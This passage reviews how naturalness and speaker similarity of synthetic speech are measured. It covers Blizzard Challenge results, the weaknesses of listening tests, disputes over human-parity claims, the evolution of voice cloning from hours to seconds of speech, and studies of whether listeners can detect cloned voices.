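In the usual test, where listeners rate short sentences one at a time, the best synthetic voices came to match recordings between about 2017 and 2021. Tacotron 2 was the first to do so, in a test that Google ran on its own systems. The Blizzard Challenge gives stronger evidence because the developers do not run the listening test. A hybrid system still won the challenge in 2017. The clearest match came in 2021, when a Microsoft voice averaged 4.17 for naturalness and recordings of the speaker averaged 4.21.

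A matching score may not mean the voice sounds as natural as a person, because the score also depends on the other voices in the test, the choice of sentences and the quality of the recordings.

### The Blizzard Challenge from 2017 to 2025

Within six years, joined recordings went from first place to disappearing from the competition.

| Year | Recordings | Entries | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Children's stories in British English, about 6 hours | 13 | Hybrid unit selection, and neural networks driving a vocoder |
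| 2018 | The same stories | 10 | Mostly neural networks; the few systems that joined recordings were all hybrids |
| 2019 | A Mandarin talk show, about 8 hours | 24 | Mostly neural networks for both spectrogram and waveform |
| 2020 | Mandarin, and the Shanghainese dialect | 16 and 8 | All neural |
| 2021 | European Spanish, about 5 hours | 14 | Mostly Tacotron 2 or FastSpeech 2 with a neural vocoder |
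| 2023 | French audiobooks, 51 hours, and 2 hours from a second speaker | 18 | All neural |

In 2017 two systems with vocoders ranked very highly for the first time, according to King. Both used neural networks to predict the speech. One passed its predictions to STRAIGHT, the hand-designed vocoder, and the other to a neural vocoder based on WaveNet.

The Edinburgh laboratory entered similar hybrid systems in the Blizzard Challenge three years running, which makes the change easier to follow. Its 2017 system kept the 2016 design but smoothed the pitch and spectrum across every join. *The CSTR entry to the Blizzard Challenge 2017* (Ronanki, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2017) reports that this system was significantly more natural than 11 of the other 15 synthesisers, and that only one was significantly more natural than it. No system sounded significantly more like the original speaker than Edinburgh's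 did.

For 2018 the laboratory kept the same recordings and neural predictions but changed the software that picked the pieces. Espic, Govender and colleagues (2018) report in *The CSTR entry to the 2018 Blizzard Challenge* that three systems were significantly more natural than the laboratory's own this time. One came from the Chinese company Sogou. It predicted mel spectrograms and generated the waveform with a modified WaveNet, as Liu, Meng and colleagues (2018) explain in *The Sogou speech synthesis system for Blizzard Challenge 2018*. A neural vocoder had therefore beaten a strong hybrid on identical recordings. The comparison across the two years is not exact, because the new selection software may have been worse than the old.

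The old trade-off between naturalness and intelligibility faded over the same period. Most of the 2018 entries were about equally intelligible, and in 2020 four systems were as intelligible as recorded speech.

The 2019 Blizzard Challenge used recordings from an internet talk show by a well-known Chinese personality, according to its call for participation. Speech experts rated one entry as natural as the recordings, but other groups of listeners did not. One would expect the opposite, since experts know which faults to listen for. If the expert group was small, a real difference could have gone undetected. Group size does not so easily explain a similar result from Adobe's team in 2023. *Generative Adversarial Training for Text-to-Speech Synthesis Based on Raw Phonetic Input* reports that experts gave the team's system higher scores than non-experts did.

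### Microsoft's entry in 2021

The 2021 task provided about five hours of studio speech from one Spanish woman. Microsoft's system, which was related to FastSpeech 2, predicted an overall speaking style for each sentence as well as the pitch and length of each sound. *DelightfulTTS* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reports that the system's naturalness score was not significantly different from that of the recordings and was significantly higher than every other entry's. The other entries all scored below 4.0. On nonsense sentences, no system was significantly more intelligible than Microsoft's.

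The runner-up, from a team in Valencia, scored 3.61 (*VRAIN-UPV MLLP's system for the Blizzard Challenge 2021*). The 0.56-point gap between the two reflects differences in training data as well as method. The Valencian team trained only on the five hours the organisers supplied, while Microsoft added about 80 hours of its own Spanish recordings, half European and half Mexican. The rules allowed this up to a limit of 100 hours, which King says the organisers set because the amount of training data had begun to exceed what many university teams could manage.

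### French in 2023

Microsoft's entry was again rated highest in 2023, when the language was French. According to slides by Perrotin and colleagues, six of the 18 entries followed FastSpeech, five followed Tacotron, and the other seven used generative models.

The organisers added two benchmarks, Tacotron 2 and FastSpeech 2, each with a ready-made HiFi-GAN vocoder, and both scored very low, according to *The DeepZen Speech Synthesis System for Blizzard Challenge 2023*. Six years earlier, Tacotron 2 had almost matched the recordings in Google's test. The design was the same, but Google's engineers had fitted the vocoder to the one voice they were building. The 2023 benchmark used freely available code, was trained on audiobooks read by volunteers and had to work out French pronunciation from spelling. Systems with the same name can therefore differ greatly in how natural they sound.

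The low benchmarks also pushed the scores of the good systems closer together, so the organisers ran a second test on only the best three or four systems in each task.

King says that the 2025 round focused on scaled-down systems and describes its language, Bildts, as the first genuinely low-resource language in the series. The round tested how well a voice can be built with little data and computing power, rather than how close the largest systems come to sounding like a person.

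### Old and new systems in one test

Scores from different years are not comparable, so the Blizzard results alone cannot show how much synthetic speech improved. *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?* (Cooper and Yamagishi, 2021) compared 187 systems in a single test. The test used English samples from six Blizzard rounds between 2008 and 2016 and from three rounds of the Voice Conversion Challenge, a similar contest for software that changes one person's recorded speech into another's voice. It also included recordings of people and several systems built with ESPnet, a free toolkit for neural speech synthesis.

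They chose 38 samples from each system and converted all the audio to the same sampling rate and loudness. Each of 304 native Japanese speakers rated one sample from every system on a scale from 1 ("very bad") to 5 ("very good").

| Best synthesiser from | Score | Significantly different from the same source's recordings? |
|---|---|---|
| Blizzard 2008 | 3.63 | Yes |
| Blizzard 2009 | 3.87 | Yes |
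| Blizzard 2010 | 4.27 | No |
| Blizzard 2011 | 4.12 | Yes |
| Blizzard 2013 | 4.01 | No |
| Blizzard 2016 | 3.63 | No |
| ESPnet | 4.33 | No |

The scores do not rise steadily. The best system of 2016 scored significantly lower than the best of 2013 and the same as the best of 2008. The 2010 winner was one of the five best synthesisers in the test, which did not differ significantly from one another, and the other four were neural systems from ESPnet. King notes that the most natural systems of 2010 joined pieces of recorded speech, so an older method apparently matched neural synthesis.

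The systems in this test spoke in different voices, which may explain why its results seem to contradict the view that neural waveform generation brought the large rise in naturalness. The 2010 teams had commercial-quality recordings of a professional speaker, and Cooper and Yamagishi found that listeners significantly preferred professional speakers to non-professional ones. They warn that a high score may reflect a pleasant voice instead of a better method. The WaveNet experiments described earlier are better evidence because all the systems in them used the same speaker.

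Speech joined from recordings can also sound extremely natural when the database suits the text, according to *Comprehensive evaluation of statistical speech waveform synthesis* (2018), an Amazon study. A good hybrid system with plenty of professional recordings could do very well on 38 test sentences and still be less dependable than a neural system.

Cooper and Yamagishi tried to account for listeners' preferences for certain voices by adjusting each listener's ratings within each challenge, then measuring how far each system fell short of that year's recordings. By this measure, the gap between the best system and the recordings narrowed over time, except that the 2010 winner was unusually good. More systems also came close to the recordings in later years. This suggests that neural synthesis did more to make high scores common than to raise the best score. The strong performance of ESPnet,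 a toolkit anyone could download, is consistent with this.

Voice conversion lagged behind and accounted for all the lowest-rated systems. Its best entry scored 2.86 in 2016, 3.55 in 2018 and 3.88 in 2020. It may have lagged partly because its teams often had only about 80 sentences per speaker, from non-professionals, while Blizzard teams usually had hours of speech.

Listeners in the test disagreed most about a neural system with a parametric design. It received almost as many ratings of 5 as of 1, so its mean rating is a poor summary of what listeners thought.

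### How the other voices change a score

Cooper and Yamagishi compared each system's new score with its original one. The order of the systems hardly changed, and within each Blizzard round the correlation between old and new scores was between 0.91 and 0.97. But the scores themselves changed considerably, typically by 0.76 points for the 2011 systems, on a scale that spans only four points. A listening test can therefore rank systems reliably, though a system's score can change from one test to another.

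Listeners tend to spread their ratings over the whole scale, whatever range of quality they hear, which researchers call range-equalizing bias. The invented example below exaggerates this bias by assuming that listeners always give the worst voice in the test a 1 and the best a 5.

| Voice | Quality out of 10 | Score with the benchmark in the test | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human recording | 10 | 5 | 5 |
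| System X | 9 | 4.5 | 3 |
| System Y | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Poor benchmark | 2 | 1 | not included |

X scores half a point below the recording when the test includes the poor benchmark and two points below when it doesn't, although X itself is the same. Including some very bad voices in a test can therefore make a good voice seem almost human, as the weak benchmarks did in 2023.

It also explains why a score above 4 means little by itself. In 2021 only the winner scored above 4. Adobe's 2023 system did so with some groups of listeners but still finished sixth of 20.

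### "Not significantly different" is not "the same"

A significance test checks whether chance could easily have produced a difference as large as the one observed. If so, there may be no real difference, or the difference may be too small to detect with that number of ratings. A small or noisy listening test can therefore fail to find a difference between almost any two voices.

Blizzard's usual analysis adds to this difficulty because it is strict. The 2017 test had 17 systems, including the recordings, and so 136 possible pairs. With that many comparisons, some differences would appear significant by chance, so the analysis requires much stronger evidence for each pair. Each system received about 517 naturalness ratings. If individual ratings typically vary by about one point around the average, two systems would have to differ by roughly a quarter of a point for the difference to count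 as significant. This reduces the risk of finding a difference where none exists, but it also makes it easier for a synthetic voice to count as equal to a human one.

Cooper and Yamagishi's test had 187 systems, which makes 17,391 pairs. They too corrected for multiple comparisons, so the "No" entries in the table of past winners are weak evidence of equality.

The 2021 result is better than that because the two averages were only 0.04 apart. The best estimate is that listeners rated the Microsoft voice almost as highly as the speaker, but with 517 ratings each and the same variation, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.16 in favour of the recordings to 0.08 in favour of the synthetic voice. Reliably detecting a real difference of 0.04 would take about 10,000 ratings per system.

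To show that two voices are equally natural, researchers would have to decide in advance on the largest difference that would not matter, for example 0.1 points. They would then need enough ratings to show that the true difference is almost certainly smaller than this limit. The range of 0.16 to −0.08 would fail this test.

Hearing two versions together can reveal a difference that separate ratings miss, as the side-by-side comparison of Tacotron 2 with recordings did.

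### The recordings vary too

A synthetic voice can also match human recordings because the recordings score low. In the combined test, the best system of 2011 scored 4.12 and was significantly worse than that year's recordings. The best system of 2016 scored only 3.63 but was not significantly worse than that year's recordings, probably because listeners rated those recordings lower. The 2016 recordings came from lively readings of children's stories, and Cooper and Yamagishi found that listeners rated human recordings of book sentences at 4.09 and news sentences at 4.36. They suspect that an expressive sentence sounds odd without the rest of the story.

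Audio quality also matters. The 2008 and 2009 rounds used recordings of the same British speaker, so both sets were completely natural in the sense that a person had spoken them. Yet listeners significantly preferred the 2009 recordings, even when only news sentences were counted. Cooper and Yamagishi listened to the samples and found the 2009 audio much cleaner.

King adds that synthetic speech has even scored as more natural than recordings in some published tests, and attributes most of these results to careless design. For example, researchers may cut a sentence out of a longer recording, so that its melody does not suit a sentence played alone.

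In the 2021 similarity test, listeners compared each sample with reference recordings of the Spanish speaker. They gave Microsoft's voice 4.35 and the speaker's own recordings 4.07. A synthetic voice can't sound more like a woman than she does herself, so the listeners were responding to something other than the speaker's identity. Perhaps she spoke the test sentences a little differently from the reference sentences, while the synthetic voice kept closer to her usual manner.

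### Short sentences, heard alone

Almost all of these tests play isolated short sentences. This keeps listeners from getting tired, but it hides some faults. King points out that drift in a voice's accent or identity is much harder to notice in a short sample. Flat intonation may also be acceptable in one sentence but become tedious over a chapter.

Listeners cannot judge whether a sentence's emphasis is right without knowing its context. "I like apples" with stress on "apples" sounds natural alone but wrong as an answer to "Who likes apples?" A synthesiser that picks a plausible reading at random will often score well on isolated sentences but fail on sentences in context.

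In Blizzard's 2017 round, listeners also heard paragraphs from the audiobooks and judged their intonation, emotion, pauses, pleasantness and the effort of listening. The ranking at the top was much the same as for single sentences. But Ronanki and colleagues explain that they made their paragraphs by joining sentences generated separately, with no information about the surrounding text. Their system still came second in overall impression by the significance tests, so competitors may not have handled context much better.

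### The claim of human parity

In 2024 Microsoft researchers presented VALL-E 2 as "achieving human parity for the first time". King rejects the claim because it relies on mean opinion scores that other researchers had reported from many different listening tests.

Scores from different listening tests cannot be compared precisely enough to show whether a system has closed the last small gap with recordings. The Festival benchmark's score shifted by 0.4 points between two rounds of the Blizzard Challenge, ten times the 0.04 points that separated the best system of 2021 from the recordings.

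King's objection is to the evidence. VALL-E 2 may well sound as natural as many recordings, but only a test in which the same listeners heard both would show it. The words "for the first time" are also doubtful, since a system in the 2021 Blizzard Challenge had already met the usual standard for one Spanish voice. That result has limits too, because the system had studio recordings of its speaker, while VALL-E 2 has to imitate an unfamiliar speaker from a few seconds of audio. A claim of parity therefore needs to specify the voice, the kind of text and the listening conditions.

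### Sharper tests

King considers the mean opinion score "no longer fit for purpose" and cites a 2024 study by Le Maguer and colleagues as solid evidence of its severe limitations for synthetic speech. King also gives the example of a developer, Sesame, which found that it could no longer learn anything useful about its systems from the score.

King recommends MUSHRA ("multiple stimuli with hidden reference and anchor") to anyone who wants a single replacement. Engineers designed it to test audio compression. A listener can switch freely between different versions of the same sentence and rates each on a scale from 0 to 100. One version is a labelled recording. A second copy of the recording is hidden among the others to check whether the listener is paying attention, and a deliberately poor version, the anchor, marks the low end of the scale.

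Small differences show up more clearly in a MUSHRA test because the listener compares the versions directly. The method suits only a handful of systems at a time, so the 2023 Blizzard organisers first put all the entries through the usual ratings, then used MUSHRA to test the best three or four in each task. DeepZen's system reached this second stage in both tasks and shared second place each time.

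In a MUSHRA test, listeners who treat the recording as the correct answer may mark down a good synthetic voice for reading the sentence in a different but equally acceptable way. Compressed music does not have this problem, because a good compressed copy should sound identical to the original.

Another option is to play listeners two samples and ask which is better. King says this can give clearer results than ratings but becomes impractical with many systems. The 2023 French task had 18 entries, two benchmarks and the recordings, which makes 210 pairs. The results are also relative, so a system that wins most comparisons in one test may lose most in another with stronger systems.

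Other tests check for particular faults. The 2023 round included French words with one spelling and two pronunciations, such as "fils", which rhymes with "peace" when it means "son" and sounds like "feel" when it means "threads". A system that confuses them may still earn a high naturalness score, since every sound in the sentence is realistic. Several teams used text models to prepare for such words. Microsoft used BERT, and Samsung asked ChatGPT about some of them.

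King favours realistic sentences that researchers write by hand to cover known difficulties, including compound nouns, foreign words, questions and emotional speech. The results then show which part of a system needs work. King criticises a published list of 100 "hard" sentences full of alliteration and odd word combinations, because nobody is likely to need them in practice.

Software can also predict listeners' ratings, which costs far less than collecting them. Developers train such predictors on ratings from past tests, but the predictors are unreliable on kinds of speech not included in their training data. Cooper and Yamagishi tried a well-known one, MOSNet, on their 187 systems and found a correlation of only 0.03 between its predictions and the listeners' ratings. The word error rate of ordinary speech recognition software correlated more strongly with the ratings, at −0.52, even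 though it does not measure naturalness.

Later predictors improved, partly through a yearly contest. *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2023* asked teams to predict the ratings of the French Blizzard samples, with separate results for the two speakers because listeners had rated them in separate tests. In 2024 the contest focused on only the most natural systems, where the differences are smallest. King sees no prospect of these tools fully replacing human listeners, because each new synthesis method produces speech unlike the examples the predictors learned from.

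## How much recorded speech does it take to copy a voice?

Current systems can copy a voice from a few seconds of speech, whereas unit selection needed hours. A few seconds are enough only because developers first train the system on tens of thousands of hours of other people's speech. The copy tends to be worst for people who sound unlike those speakers.

The table shows the change. The ratings run from 1 to 5 and come from separate listening tests, so only ratings within a row are comparable.

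| Year | Method | Speech from the person | Speech from other people | Listeners' ratings of similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Unit selection | 3 to 5 hours | None | No comparable score |
| 2010 | HMM voice adapted from another speaker | 6 minutes | 4 hours | Highest of all entries in its Blizzard task |
| 2018 | Speaker embedding | About 5 seconds | 44 hours with transcripts, and very roughly 40,000 without | 3.28 (real recordings 4.67) |
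| 2023 | Speech language model, VALL-E | 3 seconds | 60,000 hours | 4.38 (real 4.5) for audiobook readers; 3.81 (real 4.29) for speakers with varied accents |

### Hours of one person's speech

In 2008, Aylett and Yamagishi wrote in *Combining Statistical Parameteric Speech Synthesis and Unit-Selection for Automatic Voice Cloning* that a good imitation of one speaking style took 3 to 5 hours of careful recording. Copying a person's voice across different emotions was still a research problem.

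They also built voices from smaller amounts of speech, using 10, 40 and 210 minutes of George W. Bush's speeches collected from the web. For each amount they used CereProc's unit selection system, an HMM system and a hybrid of the two. Twenty-three listeners rated how natural each voice sounded reading the opening of "The Emperor's New Clothes". The HMM system did best overall, and the unit selection system could not function with only 10 minutes of speech. The test was small and did not measure how closely the voices resembled Bush's. It also put unit selection at a disadvantage, because the speeches were recorded in many rooms and some of the audio had been through MP3 compression.

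Ten minutes of speech contains about 4,300 phonemes, at the rate of the Edinburgh databases described earlier. That leaves many gaps in a unit selection voice, and another person's recordings cannot fill them. A statistical voice can make use of other people's recordings, because software can adjust the numbers that describe one person's voice until they describe another's.

### Minutes, with an average voice

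Shifting a model in this way is called speaker adaptation. Yamagishi (2008), in *Analysis of Speaker Adaptation Algorithms for HMM-Based Speech Synthesis*, describes ten years of work on it. The work began with techniques from speech recognition, where software adjusts to a new speaker to recognize their speech more accurately.

Developers first train an HMM system on several speakers together. The resulting "average voice" sounds like nobody in particular but contains what the speakers have in common, such as how a vowel changes before an "l" or how pitch falls at the end of a statement. The HMM system in the Bush experiment started from an average voice trained on more than 10 hours of speech.

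The software then uses the new person's recordings to calculate a linear transform:

μ̂ = Aμ + b

Here μ is the list of means that the average voice stores for one state of a sound, and μ̂ is the same list for the new speaker. The vector b moves each mean up or down by a fixed amount. The matrix A stretches or shrinks the means and mixes them with one another, so it can move the resonances in the spectral envelope. The software chooses the A and b that make the new speaker's recordings most probable under the adjusted model. Some versions also change the variances, from Σ to AΣAᵀ. Early systems adapted only the envelope, and later ones also adapted pitch, noise and duration.

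The same transform applies to many states, so it also moves the means of sounds the new speaker never recorded. The invented example below uses only pitch, so A and b are single numbers. Its recordings contain stressed and phrase-final vowels but no unstressed ones.

| Sound | Average voice | New speaker's recordings | After the transform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stressed vowel | 200 Hz | 118 Hz | 118 Hz |
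| Vowel at the end of a phrase | 140 Hz | 94 Hz | 94 Hz |
| Unstressed vowel | 160 Hz | None | 102 Hz |

The two recorded sounds give A = 0.4 and b = 38 Hz, so the new speaker has a lower voice and a narrower range. For the unstressed vowel, the same numbers give 0.4 × 160 + 38 = 102 Hz.

The transform needs little speech because it contains few numbers. An HMM voice with 1,000 leaves for the envelope stores 120,000 means. Six minutes of speech would give each leaf only 72 frames, far fewer than the 220 to 650 that worked best for Shannon and Byrne. A transform with one 40 × 40 matrix each for the values, their rates of change and their accelerations has only 4,920 numbers, and all the frames help to estimate them. With more speech, the software can calculate separate transforms for different groups of sounds and then move individual means toward the speaker's own averages.

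The 2010 Blizzard Challenge tested how similar such voices were to the speaker. When entrants had six minutes of his speech, listeners rated Yamagishi and Watts's adapted HMM voice the most similar to him. When they had an hour, it shared first place with two hybrid systems. Yamagishi and Watts did not use adaptation for the four-hour task, and their HMM voice sounded less like the speaker than the ordinary Festival unit selection voice did. Adaptation was therefore most useful when speech was scarce. For the smaller tasks, they started from a model of another British man, so the software may have had less to change than it would for most speakers.

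### Personal voices for patients

People with motor neurone disease gradually lose control of the muscles used for speech, and many come to depend on a device that speaks for them, as Stephen Hawking did. These devices usually had a standard voice that belonged to someone else. Yamagishi, Veaux and colleagues explain in *Voice banking and reconstruction* that patients lose part of their identity along with their speech, and may withdraw from other people, even their families.

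Voice banking means recording a person's speech while it is still clear, so that a synthesiser can use the voice later. Unit selection needed hours of recordings, which a patient who tires easily may not manage, so adaptation from a few minutes of speech was valuable. *Speech synthesis technologies for individuals with vocal disabilities*, by Yamagishi, Veaux and colleagues, introduced an Edinburgh project that offered this kind of voice banking to people with degenerative conditions such as motor neurone disease and Parkinson's disease.

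Adaptation can also help people whose speech has already deteriorated. Creer, Cunningham and colleagues adapted an average voice to three people with dysarthria, unclear speech caused by weak or poorly controlled muscles (*Building personalised synthetic voices for individuals with severe speech impairment*, 2012). They selected the recordings and model parameters carefully. Unit selection would have reproduced the slurring, but an HMM stores timing, pitch and envelope separately, so developers can, for example, take the envelope from the patient and keep the average voice's timing.

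King thinks Yamagishi and his collaborators probably coined the term "voice cloning" in their work on motor neurone disease, and cites a 2012 paper. But Aylett and Yamagishi had already used the term in 2008 for their Bush voices. They proposed replacement voices for people who had lost their larynx to surgery, and also mentioned virtual celebrity actors.

Banking a voice remained slow for patients well after research systems had become faster. According to *The voice banking process* (2020) from IASLT, the professional body for Irish speech therapists, patients typically recorded for 30 minutes a day for a couple of weeks, in short bursts to limit fatigue and slurring. They also needed a high-quality microphone and had to pay for the service themselves.

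### Seconds, with a speaker embedding

The first neural networks for speech synthesis lacked this ability to adapt because they had no per-sound means for a transform to shift.

*Neural Voice Cloning with a Few Samples* (Arık, Chen and colleagues, 2018), from the Chinese company Baidu, compared two ways to copy a voice from a few recordings. The first, fine-tuning, continues training a multi-speaker model on the new person's recordings. The second uses a separate network to calculate a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that describes the voice. Fine-tuning gave slightly better naturalness and similarity, but the embedding method took much less time and memory.

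Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis*, built a system of the second kind at Google. They first trained an encoder on speaker verification, the task of checking whether two recordings come from the same person. The encoder turned each recording into an embedding, a list of 256 numbers, and training moved embeddings of the same speaker closer together and those of different speakers further apart. They then kept the encoder fixed and trained a version of Tacotron 2 to produce spectrograms from a text and an embedding. The system can copy a new voice by calculating an embedding from about five seconds of speech and giving it to Tacotron 2 without further training, which is called zero-shot cloning.

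The encoder had learned from 36 million recordings of 18,000 Americans. The median recording lasted 3.9 seconds, which suggests very roughly 40,000 hours in total. This speech was easier to collect than ordinary TTS data because it needed no transcripts and could be noisy.

The number of speakers in the training data probably mattered a great deal. When Jia and colleagues trained encoders on speech from 1,200 people, the copies scored 2.23 for similarity. The score rose to 2.54 with 8,400 people and 3.03 with 18,000. The largest collection also came from a different source, so the number of speakers may not explain the whole gain.

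Even the best copies only partly matched the original voice. On cleaner recordings from another collection, copies of new speakers scored 3.28 for similarity, compared with 4.67 for two real recordings of the same person and 2.25 for recordings of two different people of the same sex. The copies were therefore less than halfway from the different-speaker score to the same-speaker score.

Similarity rose from 2.85 with one second of speech to 3.31 with three, then fell to 3.18 with ten. Jia and colleagues attribute the lack of further improvement to the small size of the embedding, which cannot hold much of the extra information. King adds that embeddings from speaker verification mostly reflect the physical shape of the vocal tract and miss accent and habits of intonation. He thinks a single embedding cannot reconstruct a person's identity, but it can steer a model that can already produce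 that voice or a similar one.

### A prompt to continue

Speech language models do not need a separate encoder. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced VALL-E, a Microsoft system that treats a recording of the person as the beginning of a passage and generates the rest.

An audio codec converts the recording into 75 frames per second with eight codes each, so a three-second prompt becomes 1,800 codes. VALL-E receives the phonemes of the words in the prompt, followed by those of the new sentence. A first network takes the first code of each prompt frame and continues that sequence. A second network uses the full prompt to fill in the other seven codes for each new frame.

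No weights change during this process. The first network learned to copy voices in training, where it predicted the next code in audiobook passages of 10 to 20 seconds. One person usually reads a whole passage, so the best predictions continue in the same voice. When Wang and colleagues removed the prompt from the first network's input, the similarity score that speaker recognition software gave to the output fell from 0.585 to 0.236.

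Wang and colleagues trained VALL-E on 60,000 hours of English from about 7,000 readers, 72 million times as much speech as the three-second prompt. King's lower figure of 50,000 hours matches a labelled version of the same collection. *VALL-E 2* (2024) reports that Microsoft used this version to train VALL-E's successor, which the company claimed had reached human parity.

VALL-E was tested on 40 audiobook readers who were not in its training data. Listeners rated its copies 4.38 for similarity, compared with 4.5 for the readers' real recordings and 3.45 for YourTTS, the best earlier zero-shot system. Only six people did the rating.

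### Are three seconds enough?

Three seconds of speech contain about 21 phonemes, at the rate of the Edinburgh databases. English has about 40, so the sample includes at most about half of them, usually with just one example of each. It might not contain a question or a laugh. Speakers also differ in their habits. King's example is whether someone says the year 2011 as "twenty eleven" or "two thousand and eleven". The sample almost never shows what the speaker would do in such cases, so the model fills in the gaps from other speakers.

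This works best when the other speakers resemble the person. VALL-E's training and test speakers all read audiobooks, but Wang and colleagues also tested 60 people with a wider range of accents. The copies scored 3.81 and the real recordings 4.29, a gap four times as large as in the audiobook test. Wang and colleagues concluded that even 60,000 hours of training speech did not cover everyone's voice, especially those of people with accents. King points out that VALL-E's published samples fail to reproduce Scottish accents. He suspects the model can only produce voices like those in its training data.

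Famous voices are an easier case for a related reason. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) asked 1,290 listeners whether pairs of recordings came from the same person. The speakers were 100 public figures, and a commercial system, Cartesia Sonic 3, made the clones from recordings averaging about 12 seconds.

| Pair | Listeners who answered "same person" |
|---|---|
| Two separate real recordings of one person | 69% |
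| A real recording and a clone of that person | 59% |
| Real recordings of two people of the same sex and of similar age and background | 26% |

The clones came fairly close to the real recordings, but they were of public figures, whose interviews and podcasts are the kind of audio that developers collect from the internet. If Cartesia's training data included hours of a celebrity's speech, the 12 seconds may have mainly helped select a voice the model had already learned. The result is therefore weaker evidence about how well 12 seconds would work for private people.

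In *Beyond Utterance-Level Speaker Similarity*, Zhong, Ross and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by making new recordings of two Scottish and two Australian speakers. They cloned the voices with F5-TTS and MaskGCT, two zero-shot systems whose developers had reported similarity scores comparable to or higher than those of real recordings. Listeners from each speaker's region then rated, from 1 to 5, how similar the clones were to the speaker's real reading of the same sentences.

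| Speaker | F5-TTS | MaskGCT | SPARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian woman | 3.62 | 3.30 | 1.14 |
| Australian man | 3.11 | 3.51 | 2.99 |
| Scottish woman | 2.32 | 2.65 | 3.73 |
| Scottish man | 2.22 | 2.41 | 2.83 |

Unlike the other systems, SPARC rebuilds the speaker's own reading of the sentence, so it largely keeps the accent but reproduces the sound of the voice poorly. Zhong and colleagues expected it to score lowest for speaker similarity, but it scored highest for both Scottish voices, even though listeners were told to judge the speaker's identity separately from the accent. Many listeners apparently cannot separate the two, and to them a Scottish voice without its accent no longer sounds like the same person. The study had only four speakers and did not include ratings for pairs of real recordings, so it cannot show how far these scores fall below what real speech would get.

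A larger study found a similar loss among people who speak English as a second language. Zhou, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Voice “Cloning” is Style Transfer*, recorded 86 of them in the United States and cloned each voice with ElevenLabs V3, Chatterbox and Coqui-XTTS, usually from a single sentence of about five seconds. American listeners rated the clones as more native-sounding, warmer and more authoritative than the speakers themselves. Accent recognition software classified every Coqui-XTTS clone as a major native variety such as American or British English.

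The clones also sounded more alike. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise 43 of the speakers from real recordings, and it identified the right speaker 85% of the time. A classifier they trained and tested on clones was right only 53% of the time. Guessing would be right 2% of the time, so the clones kept some, but not all, of what made each voice distinctive.

Other researchers, by contrast, complain that models do copy accents. Yang and Hansen (2026), in *Activation Steering for Accent-Neutralized Zero-Shot Text-To-Speech*, developed a way to remove the accents that zero-shot models can copy along with the voice. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Accent Analogy Guidance*, found that when a system makes someone speak another language, the accent of the sample carries over into the result. These findings are compatible with the others, since a model may copy part of an accent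 and replace the rest with more common sounds. King's criticism is that users cannot control which properties of the prompt a zero-shot system keeps.

Most similarity tests also use strangers, who have little idea of how the person normally sounds. Zhong and colleagues cite an experiment in which people distinguished recordings of their own voices from synthetic versions with 87% accuracy, mainly by accent and intonation. *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026) reports that people who heard a clone of someone they knew often recognised the person but also noticed differences. Ratings from strangers therefore probably overstate how faithful a banked voice would sound to a patient's family.

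### What a longer sample adds

Speech language models benefit more from longer prompts than systems that use fixed-size embeddings do. When Wang and colleagues extended VALL-E's prompt from three seconds to ten, the computed similarity between its speech and the speaker's rose from 0.38 to 0.48. The score for real recordings also rose, from 0.55 to 0.62, because the scoring software had more speech to compare them with. Much of VALL-E's gain may therefore come from better measurement.

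Longer recordings also did not restore what the clones in the study by Zhou and colleagues had lost from the original voices. Clones made from an average of 37 seconds of speech changed the voices in the same ways as clones made from one sentence.

Fine-tuning can use much more speech, because it changes the model itself. King notes that a commercial user would need the speaker's permission anyway and could usually obtain enough recordings to fine-tune a model. Fine-tuning Parler takes a few hours of speech, about as much as unit selection needed in 2008.

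## Can people or machines tell a copied voice from a real one?

Most people can't reliably tell a copied voice from a real one. In three recent experiments, listeners who knew some of the voices were artificial were right between 51% and 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Software does far better on fakes like those it was trained on, but it often fails on new kinds of synthetic speech. Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms if very few of the recordings are fake.

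### Does it sound like the same person?

A voice clone used for impersonation has to sound like a particular person and like a real human. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested these separately in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. They used recordings that 220 Americans had made of themselves through a website, and cloned each voice with ElevenLabs' instant cloning service from the speaker's answers to two prompts. The clips averaged about five seconds.

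In the first test, 304 listeners heard two clips with different words and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. The researchers did not warn them that some voices might be artificial, just as someone answering the phone usually gets no warning.

| Pair | "Same person" answers from the median listener |
|---|---|
| Two real clips of one person | 100% |
| A real clip and a clone of that person | 83% |
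| Real clips of two people with similar voices | 11% |

The clones were convincing, but less so than real voices. About 59% of listeners accepted every real pair they heard, and 27% accepted every pair that included a clone.

Barrington and colleagues' clones seem to have passed more often than Tang and Groh's, which passed 59% of the time, but the real recordings differed too. In Tang and Groh's study, two parts of the same interview got 91% "same person" answers, compared with 69% for clips from separate interviews. Barrington and colleagues' speakers recorded all their clips through the same website, probably with the same microphone in the same room, which makes matching easier. In both studies, a clone passed about 85% as often as a second real recording did.

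Clones also varied widely around these averages. For 26% of Tang and Groh's clone pairs, most listeners thought they were hearing two different people.

### Does it sound like a person at all?

In their second test, Barrington and colleagues played single clips, half of them clones, to 300 other listeners, who had to say whether each voice was real or artificial. Although the listeners had heard two labelled examples of each kind beforehand, they recognised only 67% of the real voices and 61% of the clones. One in five did no better than chance on the clones. Longer clips and spontaneous speech were somewhat easier to judge than shorter clips and scripted speech. Farid co-founded GetReal Labs, which develops tools for detecting AI-generated content, according to the study's 2024 preprint.

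Listeners recognised fakes more often in earlier experiments. In *Warning* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023), 529 people tested in English and Mandarin spotted 73% of the fakes in both languages. The study used one voice per language and single-sentence clips. According to *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026), many studies have found accuracies between 60% and 80%. The lower scores in newer experiments are consistent with improved synthesis, but the studies differ in too many other ways to measure a trend.

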